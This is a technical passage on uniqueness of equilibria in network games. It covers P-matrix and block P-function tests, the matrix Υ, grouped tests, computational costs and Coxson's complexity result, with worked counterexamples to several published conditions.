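The shape of the best replies can also guarantee uniqueness when a bound on their slopes fails. Belhaj and colleagues (2014) proved that the equilibrium is unique, however strong the network effects, if best replies increase with the neighbours' efforts and satisfy certain curvature conditions, such as concavity.

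### Unequal strengths and Melo's theorem

*A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) makes a stronger claim for the lowest eigenvalue. It considers substitutes on an unweighted two-way network, with κ₁ as a lower bound on own curvature and κ₂ as an upper bound on the strength of any link. The theorem states that F is strongly monotone and the equilibrium is unique whenever |λmin(G)| < κ₁/κ₂. This is correct when all links have the same strength, and it then gives the result of Bramoullé and colleagues.

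Parise and Ozdaglar show that strong monotonicity can fail when the strengths differ. Their counterexample is the ten-player game from the previous section, with nine strengths of 0.1 and one of 0.9. Here |λmin(G)| = 1 and κ₁/κ₂ = 1/0.9, so the condition holds, and Melo's formula gives a strong monotonicity constant of 0.1. But we saw that F is not even monotone.

The error is in a lemma that replaces the strength of every link by the upper bound κ₂. In v·Av, a link between players i and j contributes a positive multiple of vᵢvⱼ. Raising the link's strength lowers this contribution if the two players move in opposite directions, but raises it if they move in the same direction. In the ten-player game, monotonicity fails in a direction where the nine weakly responding players move one way and the tenth moves the other. Replacing 0.1 by 0.9 on the links among the nine adds a large positive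 amount to v·Av that is absent in the actual game. The replacement is valid for complements, because the worst case has everyone moving together and stronger links only make it worse.

The ten-player game still has one equilibrium, because we can divide each row of A by the player's strength. This works only if each player has a single strength that applies to all their neighbours. Melo also allows strengths to differ from link to link, and then the equilibrium may not be unique.

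For example, suppose four players form a complete network, and each has an own curvature and an intercept of 1. The four sides of the square have a strength of 0.9 and the two diagonals have a strength of 0.01. Melo's condition holds, since κ₂|λmin(G)| = 0.9. Yet in one equilibrium, two players at opposite corners each choose 1/1.01, or about 0.99, while the other two choose zero. Each idle player's marginal cost at zero is 0.9·1.98 − 1, or about 0.78, so neither gains by raising their action. Swapping the roles of the two pairs gives another equilibrium.

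Putting the link strengths into G before computing its eigenvalues fixes this problem. The weighted network in this example has a lowest eigenvalue of −1.79, and the test correctly fails.

The same caution applies to Melo's condition for networks that mix substitutes and complements. If G⁻ holds the substitute links and G⁺ the complement links, the condition is

|λmin(G⁻)| + λmax(G⁺) < κ₁/κ₂.

It adds the worst case for each kind of link, and it guarantees strong monotonicity if all the substitute links have the same strength.

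### The cyclic game

The one-way ring of three players has D = I, K = cI and G = P. The matrix P only rearranges the entries of a vector, so its spectral norm is 1, and each of its rows adds up to 1. Both norm tests therefore pass exactly when c lies strictly between −1 and 1. The spectral radius of P is also 1, so the contraction condition does not extend this range.

This limit is exact for complements, since the ring can have several equilibria or none once c ≤ −1. It is far too strict for substitutes, because F is strongly monotone up to c = 2 and A is a P-matrix for every c above −1. The norm tests ignore the sign of c, so they impose the same limit on both.

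The lowest-eigenvalue test doesn't apply, because P is not symmetric and two of its eigenvalues are not real. If we use the symmetric part of P instead, the lowest eigenvalue is −1/2, and the test gives c < 2, the limit for strong monotonicity.

If each player instead responds with strength c to both of the others, the ring becomes a complete network of three, and its equilibrium is unique for every intercept vector only when c is between −1/2 and 1. At c = 3 with intercepts of 1, the one-way ring still has a single equilibrium, but the complete network has an equilibrium for each player in which that player chooses 1 and the other two choose 0. Two-way links let a pair of players push each other's choices in opposite directions, which the one-way ring of three does not allow.

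## Testing games in which each player picks several quantities

A farmer may divide a season's work between two crops, and a radio user may divide a power budget among several channels. Each player's strategy xᵢ is then a list of numbers, and the interaction matrix A consists of blocks. The block Aᵢⱼ shows how each of player j's quantities affects each of player i's marginal costs. If every quantity has its own limits, X is still a box, and the P-matrix test applies to the full matrix. If a budget jointly constrains a player's quantities, a game can pass the test and still have several equilibria.

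### Why a budget breaks the P-matrix test

Suppose two players each divide one unit of effort between two activities, so that pᵢ + qᵢ = 1 with neither negative. Player i's cost is

½pᵢ² + ½qᵢ² − 3pᵢqⱼ − (3/2)qᵢ,

where j is the other player. The marginal costs are pᵢ − 3qⱼ and qᵢ − 3/2, so the q's respond to nobody and the p's respond only to the q's. If we list the q's first, A has zeros above its diagonal and ones on it, and every principal minor is 1. Without the budget, the only equilibrium in non-negative efforts is pᵢ = 9/2 and qᵢ = 3/2 for both players.

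With the budget, moving effort from q to p changes player i's cost at the rate 2pᵢ + 3pⱼ − 5/2. Player i's best reply is therefore pᵢ = (5/2 − 3pⱼ)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The game has three equilibria. In one, both players choose p = 1/2, and in the other two, one player chooses p = 1 and the other p = 0.

Between the two lopsided equilibria, player 1's p rises by 1 and the marginal cost of p falls by 2, so their product is −2. Player 1's q falls by 1 and the marginal cost of q also falls by 1, so their product is +1. If the strategy set were a box, player 1 could change q alone, and that positive product would prove that the two profiles cannot both be equilibria. Under the budget, any change in q forces an opposite change in p, so only the sum of the two products matters, and it is −1.

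### Block P-functions

The remedy is to add up the products within each player before looking for a positive one. F is a block P-function if, for every two different profiles x and y, at least one player i has

(xᵢ − yᵢ)·(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) > 0.

It is a uniform block P-function if the largest of these inner products is always at least η‖x − y‖² for some fixed η > 0.

The uniqueness proof for boxes also works here if we replace a player's whole strategy instead of a single number. If x and y are both equilibria, the inner product above is at most zero for every player. For a block P-function, this is possible only if x = y. Each player's strategy set can be any closed convex set that does not depend on the other players' choices. For a uniform block P-function, an equilibrium also exists on unbounded sets, by the same bound as for uniform P-functions.

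| Property of F | What must be positive for any two profiles | Sets on which it gives uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone | the sum over all players | any convex X |
| Block P-function | the sum for at least one player | a separate convex set for each player |
| P-function | the product for at least one quantity | a box |

Each property implies the one below it, because a positive sum must contain a positive term. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that stronger assumptions on F allow weaker assumptions on the strategy sets.

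### The matrix Υ

Checking the block P property directly would mean comparing every pair of profiles. Scutari and colleagues gave a test that reduces each block of A to one number and so produces a matrix Υ (capital upsilon) with one row per player, however many quantities each player picks. It takes three steps:

1. For each player i, find the smallest eigenvalue of the block Aᵢᵢ, which holds the second derivatives of i's cost in i's own quantities. The lowest value it takes at any profile is κᵢᵢ, the player's smallest own curvature.
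2. For each pair of players, find the spectral norm of Aᵢⱼ. The highest value it takes at any profile is κᵢⱼ, the largest effect that a change by j can have on i's marginal costs.
3. Put the κᵢᵢ on the diagonal of Υ and −κᵢⱼ everywhere else.

If Υ is a P-matrix, F is a uniform block P-function. To see this, let dᵢ be the distance between xᵢ and yᵢ. By the mean value theorem, player i's inner product equals (xᵢ − yᵢ)·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ), with the blocks taken at some point between x and y. Own curvature contributes at least κᵢᵢdᵢ², and each other player subtracts at most κᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ, so

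(xᵢ − yᵢ)·(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) ≥ dᵢ(Υd)ᵢ.

When Υ is a P-matrix, the largest of the products on the right is at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the distance between x and y. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium. The argument is valid even if the point between x and y differs from player to player, because the bounds in Υ hold at every profile.

Scutari and colleagues study users who share a set of radio channels. Each user divides a power budget among the channels to maximise their data rate, the sum over channels of log(1 + p/v). The user's power on a channel is p, and v is the noise and interference there, divided by the strength of the user's own link. The marginal gain from power is 1/(v + p), so if there are no caps on single channels, a user uses the whole budget and makes v + p equal on all the channels they transmit on. Minimising the sum of ½p² + vp, with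 the whole budget used, leads to the same choice, so the game has the same equilibria as a linear-quadratic one.

In the linear-quadratic version, each Aᵢᵢ is the identity and each Aᵢⱼ is diagonal. The diagonal of Aᵢⱼ has one entry per channel, which is the strength of the link from transmitter j to receiver i relative to i's own link. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries is its largest entry, so Υ = I − Γ, where Γᵢⱼ is the largest relative strength on any channel. This Υ is a P-matrix exactly when the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, a condition that Scutari and colleagues list among the known results for this game.

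### Best replies as a contraction

The off-diagonal entries of Υ are never positive. By the theorem of Fiedler and Pták on such matrices, Υ is a P-matrix exactly when there are positive numbers s₁, …, sₙ with

κᵢᵢsᵢ > Σ κᵢⱼsⱼ for every player i,

where the sum runs over the other players. These numbers also show how strongly players react to one another.

Let bᵢ and bᵢ′ be player i's best replies when the others play as in x and as in y. The first-order condition at each best reply, with the other one as the alternative, gives two inequalities. Adding them and applying the bounds in Υ yields

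‖bᵢ − bᵢ′‖ ≤ (1/κᵢᵢ) Σ κᵢⱼ‖xⱼ − yⱼ‖.

We can measure the distance D between two profiles x and y by the largest value of ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖/sᵢ. Each ‖xⱼ − yⱼ‖ is then at most sⱼD, so the distance between the two profiles of best replies is at most rD, where r is the largest of the ratios Σ κᵢⱼsⱼ/(κᵢᵢsᵢ). All these ratios are below 1, so the joint best reply is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two profiles closer by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives a second proof that there is exactly one equilibrium, and repeated simultaneous best replies converge to it.

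The scales sᵢ matter when one player affects the other much more strongly than the reverse. Suppose each of two players has own curvature 1, with a coupling of 10 in player 1's reply to player 2 and 0.05 in player 2's reply to player 1. Player 1's best reply can move ten times as far as player 2 does, so the joint reply is not a contraction in the ordinary distance. With s = (14, 1), the two ratios are 10/14 and 0.05·14, and r is about 0.71.

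Passing the test also implies Rosen's condition with suitable player weights. Plemmons's theorem, which the P-matrix section used for complements, gives a diagonal H such that d·HΥd is positive for every non-zero d. The bound on the inner products then implies that v·HAv is positive too. HΥ + ΥᵀH is the matrix in Sharma's small-gain condition, so the same games pass both tests when the tests use the same bounds.

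### Two activities under a budget

Parise and Ozdaglar apply the test to a game based on a model by Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2018), in which people on a network choose how much effort to put into each of two activities, such as crime and education. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be person i's efforts, and let p̄ᵢ and q̄ᵢ be the weighted sums of the neighbours' efforts, with weights from the network matrix G. Person i's cost is

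½pᵢ² + ½qᵢ² + βpᵢqᵢ − (a + δp̄ᵢ + μq̄ᵢ)pᵢ − (b + μp̄ᵢ + δq̄ᵢ)qᵢ.

The number β, between −1 and 1, measures how much one activity makes the other more costly for the same person. The parameter δ measures the neighbours' influence within an activity, and μ measures it across activities (this μ is unrelated to the constant of strong monotonicity). The original model has no constraints, but Parise and Ozdaglar allow limits on each effort and on the total.

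The own block has rows (1, β) and (β, 1), with eigenvalues 1 + β and 1 − β, so the smallest own curvature is 1 − |β|. The block for neighbour j is −Gᵢⱼ times the matrix with rows (δ, μ) and (μ, δ). That matrix has eigenvalues δ + μ and δ − μ, so its spectral norm is |δ| + |μ|. Hence

Υ = (1 − |β|)I − (|δ| + |μ|)G,

and the game has exactly one equilibrium if

(|δ| + |μ|)‖G‖ < 1 − |β|,

where ‖G‖ can be either the spectral norm or the largest row sum. If β differs between people, the one with the largest |β| sets the limit. With β = 0.4, δ = 0.2 and μ = −0.1, for example, the norm of the network must be below 2.

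To see how strict this is, suppose everyone must spend exactly one unit, so that qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. Each person then picks a single number. After scaling own curvature to 1, the interaction matrix is

I − ((δ − μ)/(1 − β))G.

If δ = μ, the players do not affect one another, because only the neighbours' total effort matters and the budget fixes that total. The equilibrium is then unique however large δ is, but Υ can still fail the test.

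The signs are usually less favourable. Parise and Ozdaglar note that μ should have the opposite sign to the product of δ and β for the model to make economic sense. For example, suppose friends encourage each other within an activity and the two activities compete for a person's time. Friends who do more of one activity then draw a person away from the other, so δ and β are positive and μ is negative. Then (δ − μ)/(1 − β) equals (|δ| + |μ|)/(1 − |β|), and Υ is a P-matrix exactly when the one-number game passes the P-matrix test. With the numbers above, three mutual friends are exactly at the limit. If the two activities are equally rewarding (a = b), any split of effort between them is an equilibrium as long as all three friends choose the same split.

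### What Υ discards

Norms are never negative, so Υ treats substitutes as complements, just as the norm tests do. In linear Cournot competition among ten firms, with own curvature scaled to 1, Υ = I − 0.5G on the complete network. This game is strongly monotone, but it fails the test because the lowest eigenvalue of Υ is −3.5. The game already fails with three firms, where the lowest eigenvalue is zero.

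Taking norms also loses information about which quantity a player affects. Suppose two radio users share two channels. User 2 interferes with user 1 only on the first channel, user 1 interferes with user 2 only on the second, and both relative strengths are 1.5. The symmetric part of A splits into one 2-by-2 matrix per channel, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.75 off it. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.25, so the game is strongly monotone. But Υ has rows (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1), so its determinant is negative and it is not a P-matrix. Υ would be the same if each user interfered with the other at strength 1.5 on both channels.

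In the other direction, the six-player one-way star with responses of 0.9 passes the Υ test although its F is not monotone. Parise and Ozdaglar conclude that neither strong monotonicity nor the Υ test implies the other, which is true when all players have equal weight. Once we allow player weights, passing the Υ test implies strong monotonicity, but the reverse is still false, as Cournot competition shows.

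For substitutes on a symmetric network, the lowest eigenvalue of G can replace the norm if every player responds to the neighbours' quantities through the same matrix K. The interactions then contribute to the symmetric part of A a matrix whose eigenvalues are the products of an eigenvalue of G and an eigenvalue of K's symmetric part. If K's symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue, the lowest product is at least −|λmin(G)|·‖K‖₂. In the two-activity game this covers negative δ with |μ| < |δ|, and F is strongly monotone if

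(|δ| + |μ|)·|λmin(G)| < 1 − |β|.

For ten players on the complete network with δ = −0.4, μ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the left side is 0.5, below 0.8, whereas the norm tests would compare 4.5 with 0.8.

### Several quantities and unequal responses

When players pick single numbers, the lowest-eigenvalue test guarantees a unique equilibrium even if players whose actions are substitutes respond with different strengths. Parise and Ozdaglar left open whether the test implies the uniform version of any of the three properties in the table when players pick several quantities and respond through different matrices Kᵢ.

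Such a game can pass the test and still have two equilibria. In one example, ten players on the complete network choose non-negative efforts xᵢ in two activities. Player i's marginal costs are xᵢ + Kᵢzᵢ − aᵢ, where zᵢ lists the others' total effort in each activity. The parameters are as follows.

| Players | Rows of Kᵢ | Intercepts aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (0.2, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.77) | (1, 0) |
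| 6 to 10 | (0.77, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.2) | (0, 1) |

Both matrices have eigenvalues 0.96 and 0.01, and |λmin(G)| = 1, so the test passes with a margin of 0.04.

In one equilibrium, players 1 to 5 each choose (5/9, 0) and the others do nothing. An active player's marginal cost is 5/9 + 0.2·(20/9) − 1 = 0 in the first activity and positive in the second. The active players' quantities in the first activity total 25/9, so an idle player's marginal cost in the second activity, the only one that rewards them, is 0.38·(25/9) − 1, or about 0.06. Because this is positive, they stay idle. Exchanging the two groups and the two activities gives the other equilibrium.

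The proof for single numbers divides each player's marginal cost by that player's strength, which leaves the player's first-order condition unchanged. It fails here because the corresponding step multiplies by the inverse of Kᵢ. This mixes the player's two marginal costs, which can change the condition wherever a limit binds. If efforts could take any negative value, an equilibrium would solve F(x) = 0, the multiplication would not change the solutions, and this game would have exactly one equilibrium.

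### Grouping players or activities

Checking the P-matrix property takes more computation as the matrix grows, so even a matrix with one row per player may be impractical for a large population. In *Structured Network Games*, Jin, Naghizadeh and Liu (2023) build a smaller matrix with one row per group. A group can be a community of players or everyone's choices in one activity. For example, shops may compete with their neighbours for walk-in customers and with different rivals online. With 20 shops and five activities each, grouping by activity replaces a 100-by-100 matrix with a 5-by-5 matrix and five 20-by-20 blocks.

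The group matrix is built like Υ, but with groups in place of players. Each diagonal entry is a group's smallest own curvature, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the largest effect of another group on it. For a unique equilibrium, the test requires this matrix to be a P-matrix, along with each group's own block in the matrix that treats every quantity as a separate player. The printed definition uses the norm of a group's own block for the diagonal, but the proof and the worked example need the block's smallest curvature. Using the norm would be unsafe because a group with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 would get a diagonal entry of 10 instead of 0.1.

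Jin and colleagues assume that each quantity has its own limits, so a group can contain only some of a player's activities. If each player's activities are all in the same group, the block P argument also works for budgets.

Grouping loses information when the members of a group differ. In one of their examples, four players have own curvatures of 10, 4, 10 and 4. The two with curvature 10 respond to each other with strength 5, and all other responses have strength 1 or 0. The full matrix is positive definite. If each group contains one player of each kind, the group matrix has 3.84 on the diagonal and −5 off it, and the test fails because the group matrix combines one member's low curvature with the other member's strong link to the other group. If the two players with curvature 10 form one group and the other two form a second, the group matrix has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 3), and the test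 passes.

In the simulations, each game had 400 players in 20 equal groups. The grouped test failed and the full test passed in 0.26% of games with weak interactions, 5.58% with medium ones and 0.05% with strong ones. The figure for strong interactions is low mainly because most of those games fail both tests. On an email network from a European research institution, grouping people by their number of contacts lost less than grouping them by department.

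Jin and colleagues state that any game passing the grouped test also passes the test on single quantities. This is correct for linear-quadratic games of complements but can fail when signs are mixed. Suppose there are two groups of two players, with own curvature 1 and no links inside a group. The block between the groups, in both directions, is 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its norm is about 0.85, so the game passes the grouped test. Replacing the entries by their absolute values raises the norm to 1.2, so the game fails the test on single quantities. Grouping can therefore strengthen the test as well as weaken it, because the grouped test takes the norm of a block before discarding the signs.

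### The cyclic game

For the three-player ring, Υ = I − |c|P, the interaction matrix with c replaced by −|c|. The test therefore passes only when |c| is below 1, the same range as for the norm tests, and the joint best reply is then a contraction with r = |c|.

The ring's much wider range under the P-matrix test depends on each player picking a single number or having separate limits on each quantity. If each player instead picks a point xᵢ in the plane, with Fᵢ(x) = xᵢ + c·xᵢ₋₁, the full matrix consists of two separate copies of the ring's matrix. It is therefore a P-matrix for every c above −1, and there is only one equilibrium if each quantity has its own limits (a box). The proof for single numbers relied on the fact that three players in a ring cannot each move in the opposite direction from the one before. In the plane, each player can move at 120° to the one before. If all three moves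 have length 1, every player's inner product is 1 − c/2, which is not positive once c reaches 2.

At c = 3, this produces a second equilibrium for suitable strategy sets. For example, each player might choose a point on a segment of length 1 that starts at the origin, with the three segments 120° apart. It is an equilibrium for everyone to stay at the origin. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to go to the far end, because the marginal cost of moving further out there is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so each player would go further if the segment were longer. When players' quantities can be tied together in any way, the ring is therefore certain to have a unique equilibrium only for c between −1 and 2, the range in which F is strongly monotone.

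## Running the checks and what they cost

The tests differ enormously in running time. Jin and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds to compute the eigenvalues for a game with 400 players, whereas computing every principal minor of a 50-by-50 matrix one at a time would take a computer thousands of years. It therefore makes sense to run the fast tests first and stop at the first definite answer. Suppose first that A is constant and that each player picks one number from their own interval.

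### The cheap tests, in order

Splitting the game into groups of players before running any test can greatly reduce the work. Two players belong in the same group if each influences the other, directly or through a chain of players. The groups can then be ordered so that each responds only to itself and to earlier groups. Every principal minor of A is a product of principal minors of the groups' own blocks, so A is a P-matrix exactly when each block is. With fifty players in ten groups of five, this leaves 310 minors to check instead of about 10¹⁵. Player weights for the whole game also exist exactly when every block has them.

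The first test is to compute the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part S. If it is positive, the game is strongly monotone and has exactly one equilibrium. If A is symmetric, it is a P-matrix exactly when it is positive definite, so a zero or negative smallest eigenvalue shows that A is not a P-matrix.

If A is not symmetric and the eigenvalue test fails, the next check depends on the signs of the off-diagonal entries. When none is positive (complements), A is a P-matrix exactly when some positive vector x makes Ax positive. A linear program can determine whether such an x exists, but it is enough to solve Ax = 1, where 1 is the vector of ones. By the theorem of Fiedler and Pták, A is a P-matrix exactly when this system has a non-negative solution.

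When the off-diagonal entries of A have mixed signs, we can run the same calculation on a matrix that keeps the diagonal of A and replaces every other entry with minus its absolute value. Passing proves that weights exist, but failing is inconclusive. The matrix Υ from the previous section already has this form, so solving one linear system always determines whether it is a P-matrix. Jin and colleagues overlook this shortcut when they estimate that their ungrouped test for 100 players takes 1.08 × 10³⁵ operations. They count every minor, but their matrix has no positive entries off the diagonal, so under a million operations are enough.

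The next step is to search for player weights with a semidefinite program, which is like a linear program except that it can require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalue. The program looks for a diagonal H with entries between 0 and 1, and for the largest t such that HA + AᵀH − tI has no negative eigenvalue. If t is positive, the weights work, and one eigenvalue calculation confirms them. According to Sun (2023), *A gallery of diagonal stability conditions with structured matrices (and review papers)*, every P-matrix has weights if it is symmetric or triangular, as well as in the two cases already met, two players and complements. In general, though, a failed search does not settle whether A is a P-matrix.

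Sun also records a theorem of Barker, Berman and Plemmons (1978) that no weights exist exactly when there is a non-zero symmetric matrix B, with no negative eigenvalue, such that BA has no positive diagonal entry. Finding such a B therefore proves that no weights exist, and this direction of the theorem is easy to check. If H worked, then AH⁻¹ + H⁻¹Aᵀ would be positive definite, and its product with B would have a positive trace (sum of diagonal entries). But that trace is twice the sum of the numbers (BA)ᵢᵢ/hᵢ, none of which is positive.

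Another linear program can identify some P-matrices for which no suitable weights exist. It looks for a matrix C such that C and AC both have dominant diagonals, meaning that each diagonal entry is positive and exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a C proves that A is a P-matrix. For any set of players, let E be the matrix that takes those players' rows from A and the remaining rows from the identity matrix. Then det E is the principal minor of A for that set. Each row of EC is the corresponding row of either AC or C, so EC also has a dominant diagonal. Matrices with dominant diagonals have positive determinants, so det E = det EC / det C is positive. Some P-matrices have no such C, so failing this test also doesn't show that A is not a P-matrix.

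| Test | Work for n players | When it decides the P-matrix question both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue of S | about n³ operations | symmetric A |
| Solve Ax = 1 and check signs | about n³ operations | complements |
| Search for weights H | one semidefinite program | two players; symmetric or triangular A; complements |
| Search for C | one linear program | not in general |
| All minors, recursively | about 7·2ⁿ operations | every A |

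### Testing every minor

If the faster tests are inconclusive, the general test is to check that all 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors are positive. There are about a million of them for 20 players and 10¹⁵ for 50. Rump (2003) proves in *On P-matrices* that none of these checks is redundant, because for every n ≥ 2 and every set of players, some matrix has a negative minor for that set and positive minors for all the others.

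The minors do share most of their arithmetic, however. Choudhury and Tsatsomeros (2020), in *How to Detect and Construct N-matrices*, print a short program based on a theorem of Tsatsomeros and Li. It singles out player 1 and checks three things: that a₁₁ is positive, that A without player 1's row and column is a P-matrix, and that the matrix with entries

aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₁a₁ⱼ/a₁₁, for i and j other than 1,

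is a P-matrix. This last matrix is the Schur complement of a₁₁. The two smaller matrices describe how the remaining players affect one another when player 1 stays put and when player 1 always adjusts to the others. Every minor that leaves out player 1 belongs to the first, and every larger minor that includes player 1 is a₁₁ times a minor of the second. The program then treats both matrices in the same way.

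Rump counts 7·2ⁿ operations for this method, compared with n³2ⁿ for computing the determinants separately. At a billion operations per second, checking a 20-player game takes less than a hundredth of a second instead of eight seconds, and a 50-player game takes three months instead of about 4,500 years. Each further player doubles the time, so a 60-player game takes some 250 years. These times apply when A is a P-matrix. Otherwise the program can stop at the first non-positive number it computes, and it often finishes much sooner.

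### One matrix through the whole order

Let A have rows (1, −1, 4), (4, 1, −1) and (−1, 4, 1). Each player treats one of the others as a strong substitute and the other as a weak complement. All three influence one another, so the game does not split into groups.

1. S has 1 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. Its eigenvalues are 4, −0.5 and −0.5, so A is not positive definite. Since A is not symmetric, it may still be a P-matrix.
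2. Some off-diagonal entries are positive, so the exact test for complements does not apply. With every off-diagonal entry replaced by minus its size, each row sums to 1 − 4 − 1 = −4. The solution of the linear system is then −1/4 for every player, and the test is inconclusive.
3. Let B have 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0, 3/2 and 3/2. Each diagonal entry of BA is 1 − 4/2 + 1/2 = −1/2, so no weights exist.
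4. Let C have rows (4, 3, 0), (0, 4, 3) and (3, 0, 4). Then AC has rows (16, −1, 13), (13, 16, −1) and (−1, 13, 16). Both have dominant diagonals, because 4 > 3 and 16 > 14, so A is a P-matrix.
5. The recursive test agrees. Here a₁₁ = 1. Without player 1, the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (4, 1), with determinant 5. The Schur complement has rows (5, −17) and (3, 5), with determinant 76. All the diagonal entries are positive too.

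The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium for every intercept vector, although no choice of weights makes it strongly monotone.

### Coxson's theorem

Coxson proved in 1994 that recognising P-matrices is co-NP-complete, so a fast method that works for every matrix would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems. *P-matrix recognition is co-NP-complete* (Foniok, 2007) sets out the proof. It starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to decide whether the nodes of a given network can be divided into two groups with at least k links between them, for a given number k. The proof turns this problem into one about P-matrices in three steps.

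Let the network have n nodes, m links and link matrix G, and let M = ℓI − G with ℓ = 2m + 1. A vector y with entries ±1 describes a cut, which divides the nodes into two camps, and y·My equals nℓ − 2m plus four times the number of links between the camps. Let r be the largest value of z·My over all vectors z and y with entries ±1. The diagonal of M is large enough that z = y at the maximum, so a cut with at least k links exists exactly when r ≥ K, where K = nℓ − 2m + 4k.

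**From signs to singular matrices.** Some matrix whose entries all lie within 1/K of those of M⁻¹ is singular (has determinant zero) exactly when r ≥ K. If r ≥ K, and z and y attain r, then subtracting yᵢzⱼ/r from each entry (i, j) of M⁻¹ gives a matrix in this range that sends the non-zero vector My to y − y = 0. Conversely, suppose a matrix N in the range sends some non-zero x to zero. Let s be the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, and let u = M⁻¹x. Since u = (M⁻¹ − N)x, no entry of u is larger than s/K in absolute value. If z holds the signs of x, then s = z·x = z·Mu ≤ (s/K)r, so r ≥ K.

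**From singular matrices to minors.** Let L be the matrix at the lower end of the range, which we may assume is not singular. Any other matrix in the range adds some fraction of 2/K to each entry of L. The determinant is linear in each of these n² fractions separately, so it is never zero exactly when it has the same nonzero sign at every corner, where all fractions are 0 or 1. Coxson built a matrix with one row and one column for each of the n² entries. Its entry in row (i, j) and column (k, l) is 2/K times entry (j, k) of L⁻¹, plus 1 on the diagonal. The principal minors of Coxson's matrix are the corner determinants divided by det L, so it is a P-matrix exactly when the range contains no singular matrix, that is, when the network has no cut with k links.

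The theorem concerns the worst case, and most matrices in applications have more structure than Coxson's. Anyone who knows which players to include can verify that a matrix is not a P-matrix by computing a single determinant. For a matrix that is a P-matrix, weights H or a matrix C give a short proof when they exist, but no known kind of short proof covers every P-matrix. If one existed, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

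### Three witnesses of failure

*On the computational equivalence of co-NP refutations* (Gordon and Shu, 2021) gives polynomial-time conversions between three kinds of short proof that a matrix A is not a P-matrix. One is a set of players with a non-positive minor. Another is a non-zero joint change v for which no product vᵢ(Av)ᵢ is positive.

To get from the minor to the change, we take an eigenvector of those players' submatrix for an eigenvalue that is zero or negative, and keep the other players' actions fixed. To get from the change to a minor, we reverse players' scales where needed to make all changes positive. We then subtract a multiple of a column of the inverse until one player's change reaches zero, drop that player, and repeat. This must eventually produce a non-positive minor, and the number of determinants we compute grows only as n².

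The remaining witness consists of an intercept vector and two sets of active players. For each set, we solve for the choices that make the active players' marginal costs zero while the other players choose zero. An active player is content if their choice is positive, and an inactive player is content if their marginal cost is positive. If the matrix is a P-matrix and there are no ties, some player must be active in only one of the sets and content in only one of them. If no such player exists, the difference between the two solutions is a joint change with no positive product. In the game with weights of 2, the sets {1} and {2} are such a witness, because both players are content in each set's solution.

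The recipe in the P-matrix section turns any of these witnesses into an intercept vector for which the game has two equilibria, so software that rejects a matrix can also display such a game.

### Rump's method

Rump looked for an exact test that does not always take 2ⁿ steps. It uses the matrix

T = (A + I)⁻¹(A − I).

For a joint change v, let u = Av + v and w = Av − v. Then Tu = w, and uᵢ² − wᵢ² = 4vᵢ(Av)ᵢ, so vᵢ(Av)ᵢ is positive exactly when T shrinks coordinate i of u. Therefore, A is a P-matrix exactly when T shrinks at least one coordinate of every non-zero vector.

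This gives one quick test that can show A is a P-matrix and another that can show it is not. If T has norm below 1 after some rescaling of the coordinates, T always shrinks some coordinate, so A is a P-matrix. By the formula for uᵢ² − wᵢ², this norm condition holds exactly when player weights exist. For the second test, Rump flips the signs of rows of T in search of a real eigenvalue of size 1 or more. If one exists, T with those signs flipped shrinks no coordinate of its eigenvector, and neither does T itself, so A is not a P-matrix. Rump tried both tests on three families of matrices, with 20 to 100 rows, that start as P-matrices and gradually lose the property. The second test first detected failure at a parameter value on average only 2 to 7% above the last value at which the first test still passed, and at most 29% above it.

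For matrices in that gap, the exact method works with G = T⁻¹, after rescaling A if necessary so that G exists. A is a P-matrix exactly when G + D is non-singular for every diagonal D with entries between −1 and 1. For a fixed vector b, consider the set of all solutions x of (G + D)x = b as D varies. If A is a P-matrix, this set is bounded and connected. Otherwise, every connected piece of it is unbounded. The method starts from one solution and uses linear programming to examine the part of the set with the same pattern of signs. If that part is unbounded, A is not a P-matrix. If it is non-empty and bounded, the method moves on to the neighbouring sign patterns. If no patterns remain to check and no unbounded part has been found, A is a P-matrix.

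The time and memory Rump's method needs depend on how many of the 2ⁿ sign patterns it visits. On 100-by-100 P-matrices that fail the weights test, it finished in 26 of 31 cases, after checking between about 2,800 and 46,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ patterns. In the other five it ran out of memory. It did poorly on matrices from the gap in the earlier experiment. The recursive test was faster on those with 20 rows, and Rump's method regularly ran out of memory on those with 50.

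### Games in which the matrix varies

If costs are not quadratic, A has to pass at every profile. A bound on the derivatives can reduce this to checking one matrix, as in the tests on networks and on Υ, but the bound may be too crude. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) show in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that an exact answer is hard to get even when payoffs are polynomials and strategy sets are bounded, convex and described by polynomials. Deciding whether such a game is monotone is strongly NP-hard once a payoff has degree three in the player's own choice. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

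With cubic costs, the entries of A are linear in x, so the smallest eigenvalue of S is lowest at a corner of the box, but a box with m quantities has 2ᵐ corners. The proof that checking monotonicity is NP-hard uses Ahmadi and Hall's result that deciding whether a cubic polynomial is convex on a box is NP-hard. The problem is hard even when each player chooses only one quantity, because if all players share one cubic cost function, the game is monotone exactly when that function is convex.

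A sufficient test writes v·Av as a sum of terms that are visibly non-negative. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with F(x) = (x₁ + x₁² + x₂, x₂). Then A has rows (1 + 2x₁, 1) and (0, 1), and

v·Av − ½‖v‖² = ½(v₁ + v₂)² + 2x₁v₁².

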